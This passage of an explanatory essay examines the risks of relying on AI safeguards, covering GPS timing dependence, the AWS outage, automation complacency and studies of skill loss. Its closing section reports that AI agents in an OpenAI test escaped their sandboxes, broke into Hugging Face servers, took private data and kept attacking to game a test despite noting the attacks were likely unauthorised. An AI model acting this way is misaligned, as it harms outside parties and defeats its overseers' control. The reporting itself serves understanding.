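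*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes using AI to check very small nuclear tests. Inspectors would measure the gamma radiation left by an explosion, and a machine-learning model would use the measurements to estimate how powerful the explosion had been. Governments could then compare the estimate with an agreed limit. If developers trained the model on unrealistic conditions, its estimates might wrongly clear or implicate a state. According to the paper, training is the only part of the method that the inspecting side fully controls.

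Imperfect verification can still be worth having. The same paper notes that a 1974 treaty limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons but did not cover nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. A second treaty covered those explosions two years later and added on-site inspections.

Relying on AI is safer for verifying arms agreements than for missile warning because there is more time to check its results. An officer who doubts a missile warning has only minutes, but if inspectors keep their original measurements, other scientists can spend months reanalysing them by different methods.

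Promises of human control would be much harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests. Inspectors can check for tests by measuring radiation, but to check human control they would need access to a state's most secret command systems to see how much of a leader's information had come through an AI. Even with that access, they could not be sure how the AI would behave in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that led to catastrophic escalation.

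## How a dependence goes unnoticed, and whether it is then unsafe

A president whose briefings all pass through an AI may not realise how much information they would lose if the AI stopped working. Nobody has relied on AI safeguards long enough to show what decades of dependence on them would do, so the best evidence comes from older technologies. The time signal from navigation satellites is an unusually well-documented case, because British engineers and officials have published warnings about it since at least 2011.

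### How a useful service drops out of sight

Most people use satellite navigation, such as the American Global Positioning System (GPS), to find out where they are. Machines also use it to tell the time. Each satellite carries atomic clocks, and a cheap receiver on the ground can use the satellites' signals to keep time to within about a millionth of a second.

People first stop thinking about such a service because it works. The armed forces that created GPS expected interference and kept other ways to navigate. Civilian users had little reason to do the same, since the signal was free and rarely failed. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Navigation Space Systems* (2011) describes how people take such a convenient technology for granted and stop practising the alternatives. Its simplest example is a driver who follows a satellite navigator and has not bought a new road map for years.

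The alternatives then lose customers, and with them money and staff. *Satellite-derived Time and Position* (2018), an expert review for the UK government, notes that a receiver costing a few pounds can match the accuracy of an atomic clock costing tens of thousands. A company that already has the receiver will find the clock hard to justify. Governments make similar decisions. The Academy learned while preparing its report that the United States had closed its LORAN-C stations, which transmitted navigation signals from the ground. Engineers had shown that an improved version, eLoran, could stand in for satellites, but nobody had secured the money to run it.

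Suppliers adopt the service too, and their customers inherit the dependence without deciding to. A hospital might buy a master clock, or set its computers by an internet time service, because it wants a source of time other than satellites. The 2018 review warns that some of these sources get their time from a satellite receiver.

A list of the hospital's suppliers would include the company that made the clock but not GPS, because nobody bills the hospital for it. Both British reports therefore recommended that important services record their indirect reliance on satellites as well as their direct use.

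Contingency plans are often not fully tested until a real failure. Jamming the time signal on purpose would disrupt working services, so officials have a good reason to put off such a test. The Royal Academy of Engineering nevertheless suggested that the government consider jamming the signal for a few hours, with suitable warnings, so that users could find out whether their plans worked.

Each decision in this sequence can be sensible by itself, and regulation can interrupt the sequence. The 2018 review found that dependence was generally lower in safety-critical systems, where standards and testing are stricter. Unlike American phone companies, British ones had also mostly avoided putting GPS receivers at individual mobile base stations. They sent out timing from a few central sites, some of which had their own atomic clocks.

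### What telecoms, power and finance take from satellites

| Sector | What it uses satellite time for | Accuracy it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone networks | Keeping base stations in step, so that their transmissions do not collide | About 1.5 microseconds for some 4G services |
| Electricity grids | Comparing measurements made at the same instant in different places | 1 microsecond |
| Financial markets | Recording when each trade happened, and rejecting stale orders | 100 microseconds under the strictest European rule |

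These figures come from *Satellite-derived Time and Position*, which also shows how a dependence can deepen while the equipment stays the same. By 2018, National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity transmission network, had used satellite-synchronised clocks for more than 15 years. Without the signal, these clocks keep running but typically drift by two milliseconds in a couple of hours.

The time a drifting clock stays accurate enough is the error the job allows divided by the rate of drift. A clock that drifts at a steady millisecond an hour stays within 1 millisecond for an hour, but within 1 microsecond for less than four seconds. If an operator installs new substation equipment that needs microsecond accuracy but keeps its old clocks, the time it has to arrange a substitute falls from an hour to less than four seconds.

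National Grid knew about the problem. When it lost satellite time, it often had to send staff to the affected substations to monitor the equipment on site. That works for a local fault, but in a nationwide outage National Grid would have struggled to staff every substation, and staffing even the most important ones would have taken several hours.

The sectors also depend on one another. Phone networks need electricity, the grid uses satellite time to locate faults, and repair crews use satellite navigation to reach them. The Royal Academy of Engineering called the result an "accidental system with a single point of failure". It added that nobody oversaw all the services involved, so nobody could reliably predict the effects of a serious disruption.

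Even a fallback may be part of this accidental system. In 2009, researchers aboard the ship Galatea switched on a GPS jammer with less than a thousandth of the power of a mobile phone. The electronic charts showed false positions, and the autopilot quietly steered off course. The crew would normally have fallen back on radar and the gyrocompass, but both gave warnings because they also took inputs from GPS. The ship's owners later fitted eLoran, a ground-based radio navigation system.

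Seven years after the Academy's report was published, the 2018 review found that awareness of the dependence still lagged behind the dependence itself. The UK government's *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023) again described critical sectors as relying on satellites, "in many cases without their explicit knowledge".

An earlier study by London Economics estimated that losing the satellites for five days would cost Britain £5.2 billion. That is a serious loss, but far short of a global catastrophe.

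### The wrong time in January 2016

GPS time does not include the leap seconds occasionally added to civil time, so the satellites broadcast a correction that receivers use to convert one to the other. The correction consists of a whole number of seconds, a tiny offset, and a rate of drift multiplied by the time since a reference date.

In January 2016, the operators retired the oldest satellite in the GPS fleet, which exposed a problem in the ground software, according to the US Air Force statement in the RNT Foundation's *GPS Anomaly* (2016). Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, found that satellites then began broadcasting a correction with a reference date in May 2014 and an offset of −13.7 microseconds, when the true offset was a few billionths of a second. Over the 20 months since the reference date, the correction's drift term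 had added back about 0.7 microseconds, so a receiver that applied the whole formula was wrong by about 13.0 microseconds.

Over nearly 14 hours, 15 of the 30 satellites broadcast the bad correction at some point. Positions stayed accurate because receivers calculate them from GPS time and do not need the correction. A 13-microsecond error in the navigation signal could have been far more dangerous, because light travels almost 4 kilometres in that time.

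At 2 a.m. on 26 January, hundreds of alarms went off in the control centre of a British telecoms operator. Its atomic clocks kept the network running, but staff took four days to clear the alarm logs and return everything to normal. The 2018 review also lists the loss of digital radio services in Britain, disrupted digital television in Spain and problems with public safety communications in the United States. *GPS error caused 'havoc' for companies* (The Daily Star, 2016) reports that several telecoms companies had 12 hours of system errors. In *An update on recent GPS timing issues*, Dagle (2016) told electricity engineers that some clocks had had problems.

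This was a mild test, because the satellites kept transmitting and at least one accurate version of the correction was available everywhere on Earth throughout. A receiver that followed the published specification would have rejected the bad version, because each correction is valid for only six days around its reference date. Chronos Technology (2016) recorded some receivers that were unaffected, and eLoran also kept the right time. Whether an operator had alarms that night could therefore depend on a detail of receiver software that few buyers would have known to ask about.

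GPS operators learned of the error from users, whose complaints reached them through the US Coast Guard and another operations centre. The Air Force confirmed the problem more than eight hours after the first bad broadcast and fixed it about five hours later.

Nobody counted how many organisations discovered that night that they relied on satellite time. The incident shows that the shared weakness was real, but the evidence that people had failed to recognise it comes mainly from the British reviews.

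### An inherited failure in the cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers could not connect to AWS's DynamoDB database in northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as AWS's most popular region.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automatic system that keeps the database's internet addresses up to date. For reliability, three copies of one program apply the updates. One copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the database's main address, an even newer list was in place, and it overwrote that list with its old one. Another copy, which was clearing away old lists, then deleted that one too. This left no addresses, and engineers had to restore them by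 hand.

They did so in under three hours. However, the system that starts new virtual servers relies on DynamoDB to keep track of the physical machines, and it had lost track of many of them. When it tried to catch up, it stalled under the backlog. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers tried several remedies before one worked. Most services did not fully recover until the following afternoon, more than 14 hours after the failure began. People who had probably never heard of DynamoDB got busy tones when they phoned companies that used AWS's call-centre software.

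A less visible dependence affected customers far from Virginia. A defect in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, made it look up certain users' permissions in Virginia. For about an hour and a half, those users could not run queries in any AWS region. A German company that kept all its data in Europe could have lost access because of a fault in Virginia, and its own records, though accurate, would not have shown that risk.

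AWS's customer-support site switched to its fallback region as planned, but one component began returning wrong answers about customers' accounts and locked customers out. The designers had prepared for that component to fail completely, but not for it to return wrong answers. The GPS error was similar, because a backup clock that takes over when the signal disappears does not necessarily take over when the signal is wrong.

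Other preparations worked better. Customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Servers that were already running stayed up.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure in its US-East region that had also spread to other services. The company therefore knew about the general danger but had not found every path a failure could take. InfoQ reports that the 2025 outage set off a debate about whether customers should spread their systems across several regions or leave the public cloud. Using several regions would not have helped the Redshift customers, because the defect affected every region.

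### The argument that unrecognised dependence is unsafe

These cases seem to support the principle that nobody can depend safely on what they do not recognise. The argument for it starts from the fact that equipment wears out, suppliers alter their products and attackers learn new methods. To keep a reliance safe, somebody has to monitor the thing relied on, protect it from new threats and arrange a replacement if it starts to fail. People do this only for things they have identified, so a dependence that nobody has identified eventually becomes unsafe.

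The argument is weakest where it claims that people look after only what they have identified as a dependence. The US Air Force maintains GPS for everyone, including a hospital that doesn't realise its clock depends on satellites. A landowner who keeps a forest for its timber may protect the village below from landslides without anyone in the village knowing.

This kind of protection can last for decades, but it does not respond to the needs of the people it protects. If the price of timber rises, the landowner may cut down the forest without warning the village, because neither side knows that the forest protects the village.

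The argument also conflates two meanings of "safe": that a reliance is unlikely to fail, and that people have good reason to believe this. People who don't know about a reliance lack that good reason, but their ignorance does not by itself make the reliance more likely to fail today.

### Who has to recognise it

Whether the principle is true also depends on who has to do the recognising and what they have to do about it.

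| Grade of recognition | Example | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody knows | Engineers warned in 2011 about shared reliance on satellites | The people running a particular service may never hear the warning |
| The people responsible know | National Grid knew that its clocks drifted without the signal | They may lack the staff or money to prepare fully |
| The people responsible have made provision | The British telecoms operator had atomic clocks ready to take over | The fallback may share the original weakness |

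If a dependence counts as recognised whenever somebody knows about it, recognition does very little for safety. A programmer at AWS wrote the code that made Redshift look up permissions in Virginia, so at least one person probably once knew about that dependence. The British warnings were public for years while critical sectors went on relying on satellites without realising it.

If recognising a dependence includes preparing for a failure, the principle is much more plausible but nearly true by definition. It amounts to little more than the claim that people who have not prepared for a failure are unprepared. Under this definition, the laboratory director who knows that the binder is useless still has an unrecognised dependence.

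Knowing about a dependence evidently helps people prepare for its failure, but working alternatives to satellite time and position services have taken a long time to produce. The telecoms operator made provision once it learned of its dependence, while National Grid had a partial solution that would not have worked nationwide. According to UK government guidance, the government has gone from commissioning reviews to publishing a framework for more resilient services, but the country still gets its time and position services almost entirely from satellites.

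### The ozone layer

The clearest counterexample to the principle is the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. People depended on it for all of prehistory and most of recorded history without knowing it existed. They didn't monitor or protect it, but they came to no harm because nothing they did could damage it.

People who relied on the ozone layer without knowing about it were safe, though a defender of the principle might say they were only lucky. The layer was very unlikely to fail in any given century, and their ignorance did not change that. Similarly, someone who crosses a sound bridge is safe even if they have never wondered who inspects it.

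Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals seemed unusually safe because they do not burn and are not very poisonous. But they last long enough to drift into the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Some scientists already knew that ozone blocked ultraviolet light, but manufacturers had no reason to connect that fact with refrigerators. Researchers eventually made the connection, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase the chemicals out.

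The ozone case therefore shows that the principle does not always hold, though it supports the principle for the period after conditions change. Nobody could deliberately protect the ozone layer until scientists understood both what it did and what was damaging it. They learned this early enough for governments to act, but the earlier centuries of safety had not guaranteed that they would.

### Acting without thinking

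The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead appears to reject the principle. In *An Introduction to Mathematics*, he attacked the common advice that people should always think about what they are doing. MacTutor quotes him as writing that civilisation advances "by extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking".

Whitehead was writing about mathematical notation. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper can carry the digits without remembering why carrying works, which leaves their mind free for the larger problem. Schneider (2018), in *QOTD*, quotes the lines that follow, in which Whitehead compares acts of thought to cavalry charges. An army can make only a few charges, needs fresh horses for them, and should save them for decisive moments.

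This is a good objection to the view that people should think constantly about everything they depend on. But Whitehead wanted to save thought for the moments that need it, so someone still has to notice when those moments come. That is easy with arithmetic, because its rules do not change and anyone who doubts an answer can work it out another way. It is harder with a time signal or an AI model, which can change while its users carry on as before.

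The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why people stop paying attention to what they rely on. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that people can trust objects, although most philosophers who write about trust hold that people can trust only other people, or groups of people, and merely rely on objects. To trust an object in Nguyen's sense is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. A walker normally trusts the ground this way. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, she still relies on the ground to hold her up, but she tests it before each step and no longer trusts it. Nguyen thinks that people have to take this unquestioning attitude towards many things, because their minds are limited and they have too much to deal with.

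On this account, people have to stop paying attention to some things to get anything done, and telling engineers to be more vigilant will probably not prevent it. But people can trust something without questioning it and still know that they depend on it. A climber halfway up a cliff can stop thinking about her rope and still know exactly what is holding her up, and before the next climb she can ask whether the rope is too old. Nguyen accepts that trust can begin with careful thought and that people can question it again later.

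Staff at the hospital with the master clock have an unquestioning attitude towards the clock. They could decide to question it, but not GPS, because they do not know that the clock uses GPS.

Nguyen also quotes a trail-running manual's advice not to trust stiles, bridges and other wooden structures, which cause some of the worst injuries. A runner who follows this advice can safely cover most of the route without thinking about her feet, because another runner has told her where to slow down. Organisations could use a record of their dependences in the same way, to know where to take care.

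### When specialists know on everyone's behalf

Perhaps only a few specialists need to recognise a dependence. Airline passengers do not know which parts would cause a crash if they failed, but mechanics do, and passengers are safer relying on the mechanics than inspecting the engines themselves. The people responsible for a service can delegate to specialists in the same way.

For this to work, the specialists have to know about the dependence as well as the service. The GPS operators understood their satellites extremely well, but only discovered that a timing error was causing trouble when users complained. AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to identify what had gone wrong with DynamoDB, and then had no procedure for handling a second failure in a system that depended on it. In both cases, the experts knew much more about their service than about what would happen to the people who used it.

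A customer's experts can have the opposite problem. The hospital's technicians may know every machine that takes its time from the master clock but nothing about the receiver inside the clock. The dependence can then go unrecognised even though somebody understands each part of it.

To bring this knowledge together, the 2018 review proposed that operators of critical services report their direct and indirect reliance on satellites to the government department responsible for their sector, and that the Cabinet Office assess the total. Most people could then remain unaware of the dependence with little harm, provided that operators reported honestly and officials had the authority to act on what they learned.

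### What is left of the principle

A weaker version of the principle still holds. An unrecognised dependence may be safe for a time, but nobody can deliberately keep it safe when conditions change.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an unnoticed dependence can matter. Suppose a service has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure each year. Over 20 years, users who do not know that they depend on it face about a 2% chance of such a failure, which may be lower than most risks they do worry about. Then a new threat raises the yearly chance to 5%. If the users carry on as before, they face about a 64% chance of a serious failure over the next 20 years. If they notice the change and have a fallback working within two years, the chance of a serious failure before the fallback is ready is about 10%.

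People can prepare for failures whose causes they have never identified. A shop that can take cash will stay open when its card machine stops, whether the fault lies in a cable, a bank or a satellite. General preparations like these are often the cheapest kind. But a function that has a substitute ready in time does not depend on the thing that failed. The cash box removes the shop's dependence on the satellite, so it is not an example of an unrecognised dependence that people have kept safe. The shopkeeper also needs to be right that the cash box works. If its electronic lock needs the same network as the card machine, the shop will close.

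Another objection is that people can learn from the first failure. Many do, and that can be reasonable. The January 2016 failure disrupted some radio broadcasts and a night's sleep, and the telecoms operator installed a software patch once it knew the cause. This is a much worse way to learn about a safeguard against engineered pathogens, because the first dangerous order that gets through might start a pandemic.

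AI safeguards are also unlikely to have the long period of stability that made ignorance of the ozone layer harmless. Developers update their models, sometimes under the same name, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and attackers change their methods. An unrecognised dependence on AI could therefore become unsafe within months, while the people relying on it saw no difference in the service.

The weaker principle allows relying on AI to control other dangers if the people responsible know what the AI safeguard depends on, watch for changes and have a fallback that works without it. The hypothetical DNA laboratory has no such fallback.

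## What relying on AI does to human skill and vigilance

Even if the hypothetical laboratory had kept its biologists, they might be unable to take over from its AI. People who work with a reliable machine may check its output less carefully because it is usually right, a tendency known as automation complacency. They may also lose the skill to do the work themselves, and colleagues who join later may never learn it.

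A complacent biologist could still catch the AI's wrong verdict on an order if she checked it properly, but one who has lost the skill could miss the danger however long she studied the order. Complacency does harm while the AI is running, whenever it makes a mistake that nobody checks. Lost skill does most of its harm after the AI stops, though it also makes people worse at checking the AI in the meantime. Researchers can measure complacency by letting the AI give a wrong answer and seeing who notices, but to measure skill they have to test people without the AI.

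### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

The psychologist Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers who automate a plant leave its operators the tasks that the engineers could not automate. A computer runs the plant on ordinary days, and the operators have to take over when something goes wrong. They then need more skill than usual, but they have not been able to practise by running the plant on ordinary days.

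Experienced operators can move a plant smoothly to a new level with very few actions. After years of only watching it run, they may overcorrect and make it swing back and forth around the target. They also find it harder to recall how the plant behaves, because people remember best what they use often. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

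Operators who have never run a plant by hand are worse off. Bainbridge thought that they would not retain classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job manually, and that later generations would lack their skills. A company could therefore automate a job, confirm that its staff can still do it by hand, and lose that ability when those staff retire.

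Watching a machine is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator may have no good way to judge a computer's decisions, because engineers install the computer to do the job better than the operator does.

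Bainbridge based her argument on earlier research, mostly about industrial plants and aircraft. Unlike with the controllers she described, people can ask modern AI to explain its decisions. That could make checking easier, provided they can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### How a better AI can let more mistakes through

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed studies of people working with automated systems. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Someone who looks away from a machine that usually works may therefore be attending to a task that needs her more, rather than being lazy.

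In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after people had repeatedly seen a system work correctly. They distinguished wrong advice from missing advice. In the DNA laboratory, automation bias might lead a biologist to believe the AI when it wrongly says that a suspicious sequence is harmless. If the AI fails to flag the order at all, she might never look at it because of complacency.

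Less checking can cancel out the benefit of a better machine, as in the missile-warning example, or let more mistakes through than before. In another invented example, an AI misjudges 10 of every 1,000 orders and an alert reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, so 1 gets through. The AI is then improved until it misjudges only 2 in 1,000. If the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only 40% of them, 1.2 get through on average.

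More checking does not always help, though. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites an analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, by 20% in relative terms, and cut the rate of missed adenomas by 55%.

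Most of the additional growths were tiny. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* found a smaller benefit across 17,604 colonoscopies, with a detection rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. It found no significant difference for advanced adenomas. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancers or deaths.

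In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use AI perform without it. Four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

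The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might have caused the fall.

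Budzyń and colleagues themselves listed the increase as a limitation. It happened mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may have grown by less than these figures suggest, since they had stopped doing screening colonoscopies. But patients from a waiting list may also differ from the earlier ones in ways the researchers did not record.

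Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the question in a study planned in advance instead of using past records. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

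| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian trial found no significant change in unaided detection in either group. However, its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The doctors also went through the phases in a fixed order, and three of the inexperienced ones performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The two studies are therefore compatible with a modest loss of performance or with none.

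The Polish figures with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the patients were similar and AI helped as much as it had in trials, the rate should have risen. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials overstate the benefit of AI, partly because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working unaided.

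If the Polish effect is real, it may reflect complacency rather than a loss of skill in the usual sense. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less thoroughly out of habit, as if the AI were still helping. Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI.

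The Norwegian trial also leaves open whether AI prevents beginners from improving. The inexperienced doctors' adjusted detection rate hardly changed between their first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average. They might have been expected to improve with that much extra practice, but without a similar group that never used AI, nobody can tell whether they would have improved without it.

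### Learning a skill with AI at hand

A randomised experiment on programmers provides better evidence that AI can keep people from learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 Python programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

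The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives a slightly larger gap in its summary, 50% against 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster, taking about 23 minutes against 25 for the group without AI. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they check an AI's work. Those without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

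Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four people let it write all the code, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others also let it write the code but then asked questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Another seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, scoring 65% in 22 minutes. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the keener learners may have chosen the better ones.

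The experiment also lasted only about an hour, and the researchers told participants to work as fast as they could. It did not test whether the gap would last, or whether the AI group would catch up after using Trio a few more times. It shows people failing to learn something new, so it does not establish that experts lose what they already know.

Many participants who were supposed to work without AI also used it anyway. In the first pilot, 35% did, and in the second, about a quarter did despite explicit warnings. An employer that asks its staff to practise without AI may have the same problem.

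*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Since participants chose whether to ask, some of this difference may reflect existing differences between those who asked and those who didn't.

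Very strong learners may respond differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill. The paper found no such pattern among users who had qualified for either of two elite contests, ICPC and IOI. Among newer users who reached ICPC, a larger shift towards AI use was associated with better performance without AI.

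The paper attributes this to qualifying rounds selecting people who use AI to practise more and excluding those who use it to avoid practising. This explanation is plausible, but the data cannot establish causation. If it is right, a laboratory could let trainees use AI freely, then test them without it to find out who had learned to screen.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure what a few people have learned. Records of AI use cover far more people, but they show what people produced with AI, not what they could do without it.

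### Whether people notice the change

Shen and Tamkin also asked participants how much they had learned. Those with AI rated their learning lower than those without it, so on average they had some idea that they had learned less. But they answered after taking the quiz, which may have shown them how little they knew. The average ratings also don't show whether any individual judged their own learning correctly.

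Most jobs have no quiz that would reveal a loss of skill. A doctor who misses an adenoma sees what looks like a healthy bowel and moves on to the next patient. The Polish doctors performed an average of about 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the second period. At the old detection rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about 10 of those 34 patients, and at the new rate in about 8. No doctor could distinguish that difference from bad luck by looking at their own results. The fall became visible only when the researchers combined the records of all 19 doctors.

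Complacency may be even harder to notice in oneself. A reviewer who has stopped checking an AI's verdicts sees a long series of orders with no apparent problems, which is also what she would see if she checked carefully and the AI were always right.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

People lose nothing important when they forget a skill they will never need. Shen and Tamkin point out that accounting software let professionals stop doing raw calculations and focus on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. They expect programmers to have less need to remember exact syntax as AI tools spread. Understanding what the code does remains useful because someone has to recognise when the code is wrong.

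Whether people need the skill to take over depends on what happens when the machine stops. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, because then nobody has to take over. The DNA laboratory could stop for a few days by holding its orders. Pilots cannot stop an aircraft in the air, so they need to practise their responses until these become automatic. Some failures, such as those in certain nuclear reactors, develop within seconds, too fast for human judgement. Bainbridge thought that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

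She suggested preserving the skills worth keeping by letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator. The Polish doctors already did plenty of work without AI, so if AI did cause their detection to fall, periods of unaided work are not always enough to preserve skill. Budzyń and Romańczyk still do not think doctors should avoid AI, according to The Hospitalist. That seems reasonable when the AI is nearly always available, because patients benefit from it most days.

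### How seriously experts take overreliance

*The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the word "enfeeblement" for what happens when people come to depend on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves. It lists enfeeblement among the ways AI could gradually undermine people's control over their own affairs.

Experts rated 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in late 2025, and overreliance was not among the five most severe. Assuming that people take pragmatic precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was above 5% for every risk. It was above 10% for only five risks, which did not include overreliance, so their estimate for overreliance lies between 5% and 10%.

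That is high, but the survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than the death of a large share of humanity. The estimates may also all be too high, because people who answer such surveys may be reluctant to give very small probabilities. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 71% chance of at least one by late 2030, though the true combined figure would be lower because the risks overlap.

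### Specialists who guard against rare catastrophes

None of these experiments tested people whose job is to stop a rare catastrophe. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies found growths in roughly a quarter to a third of their patients, so they had regular practice on real cases. A biologist who screens DNA orders may never see one from an attacker, and officers on missile-warning duty may never see a real attack.

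These specialists get most of their practice from harmless cases that look suspicious. If the laboratory's old database flagged 500 orders a year and its AI flags only 10 (invented numbers), the biologists lose 98% of their cases. The 10 that remain are probably the hardest, and the biologists no longer have easier ones to learn from.

Such people may also have less skill to lose than a doctor or a pilot, because someone who has never faced a real attack has no experience of one to forget. AI could even generate realistic attacks for them to practise on. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. If the same AI generated the practice attacks and screened the real orders, the biologists might learn to catch only the attacks that it would have caught anyway.

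Detecting a decline in such specialists' skill would also take an enormous number of cases. Suppose the biologists used to recognise 99% of dangerous orders and now recognise 95%, so that they miss five times as many. Researchers would need about 280 dangerous orders from before the change and 280 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1 order in 10,000 is dangerous, the laboratory would have to receive 2.8 million orders in each period. Its managers would almost certainly not detect the decline from ordinary records, so they would have to test the staff deliberately.

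## How safeguards that rest on AI can fail

Even alert and skilled staff cannot prevent every failure of an AI safeguard. The AI may do something that nobody authorised, or several safeguards may fail together because they share a weakness. A company or government may withdraw the AI. And if the safeguard works for years, people may take greater risks under its protection, so its eventual failure does more damage.

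### Agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In the test, ExploitGym, the agents had to attack programs from inside sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep their actions from affecting outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents reached the internet anyway, set up a message board on OpenAI's own systems and searched other companies' computers for solutions to the test. They gained full control of one Hugging Face server and obtained a limited amount of private data.

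Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to reconstruct what the agents had done during six days of work at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of that report, about 1,200 agents used the message board.

The agents were cheating on a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents sometimes wrote in their reasoning that an attack was probably unauthorised, but the attacks continued. OpenAI found that most agents already had the required answer but kept going because they expected the marking program to check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the extra days of intrusion gained them nothing.

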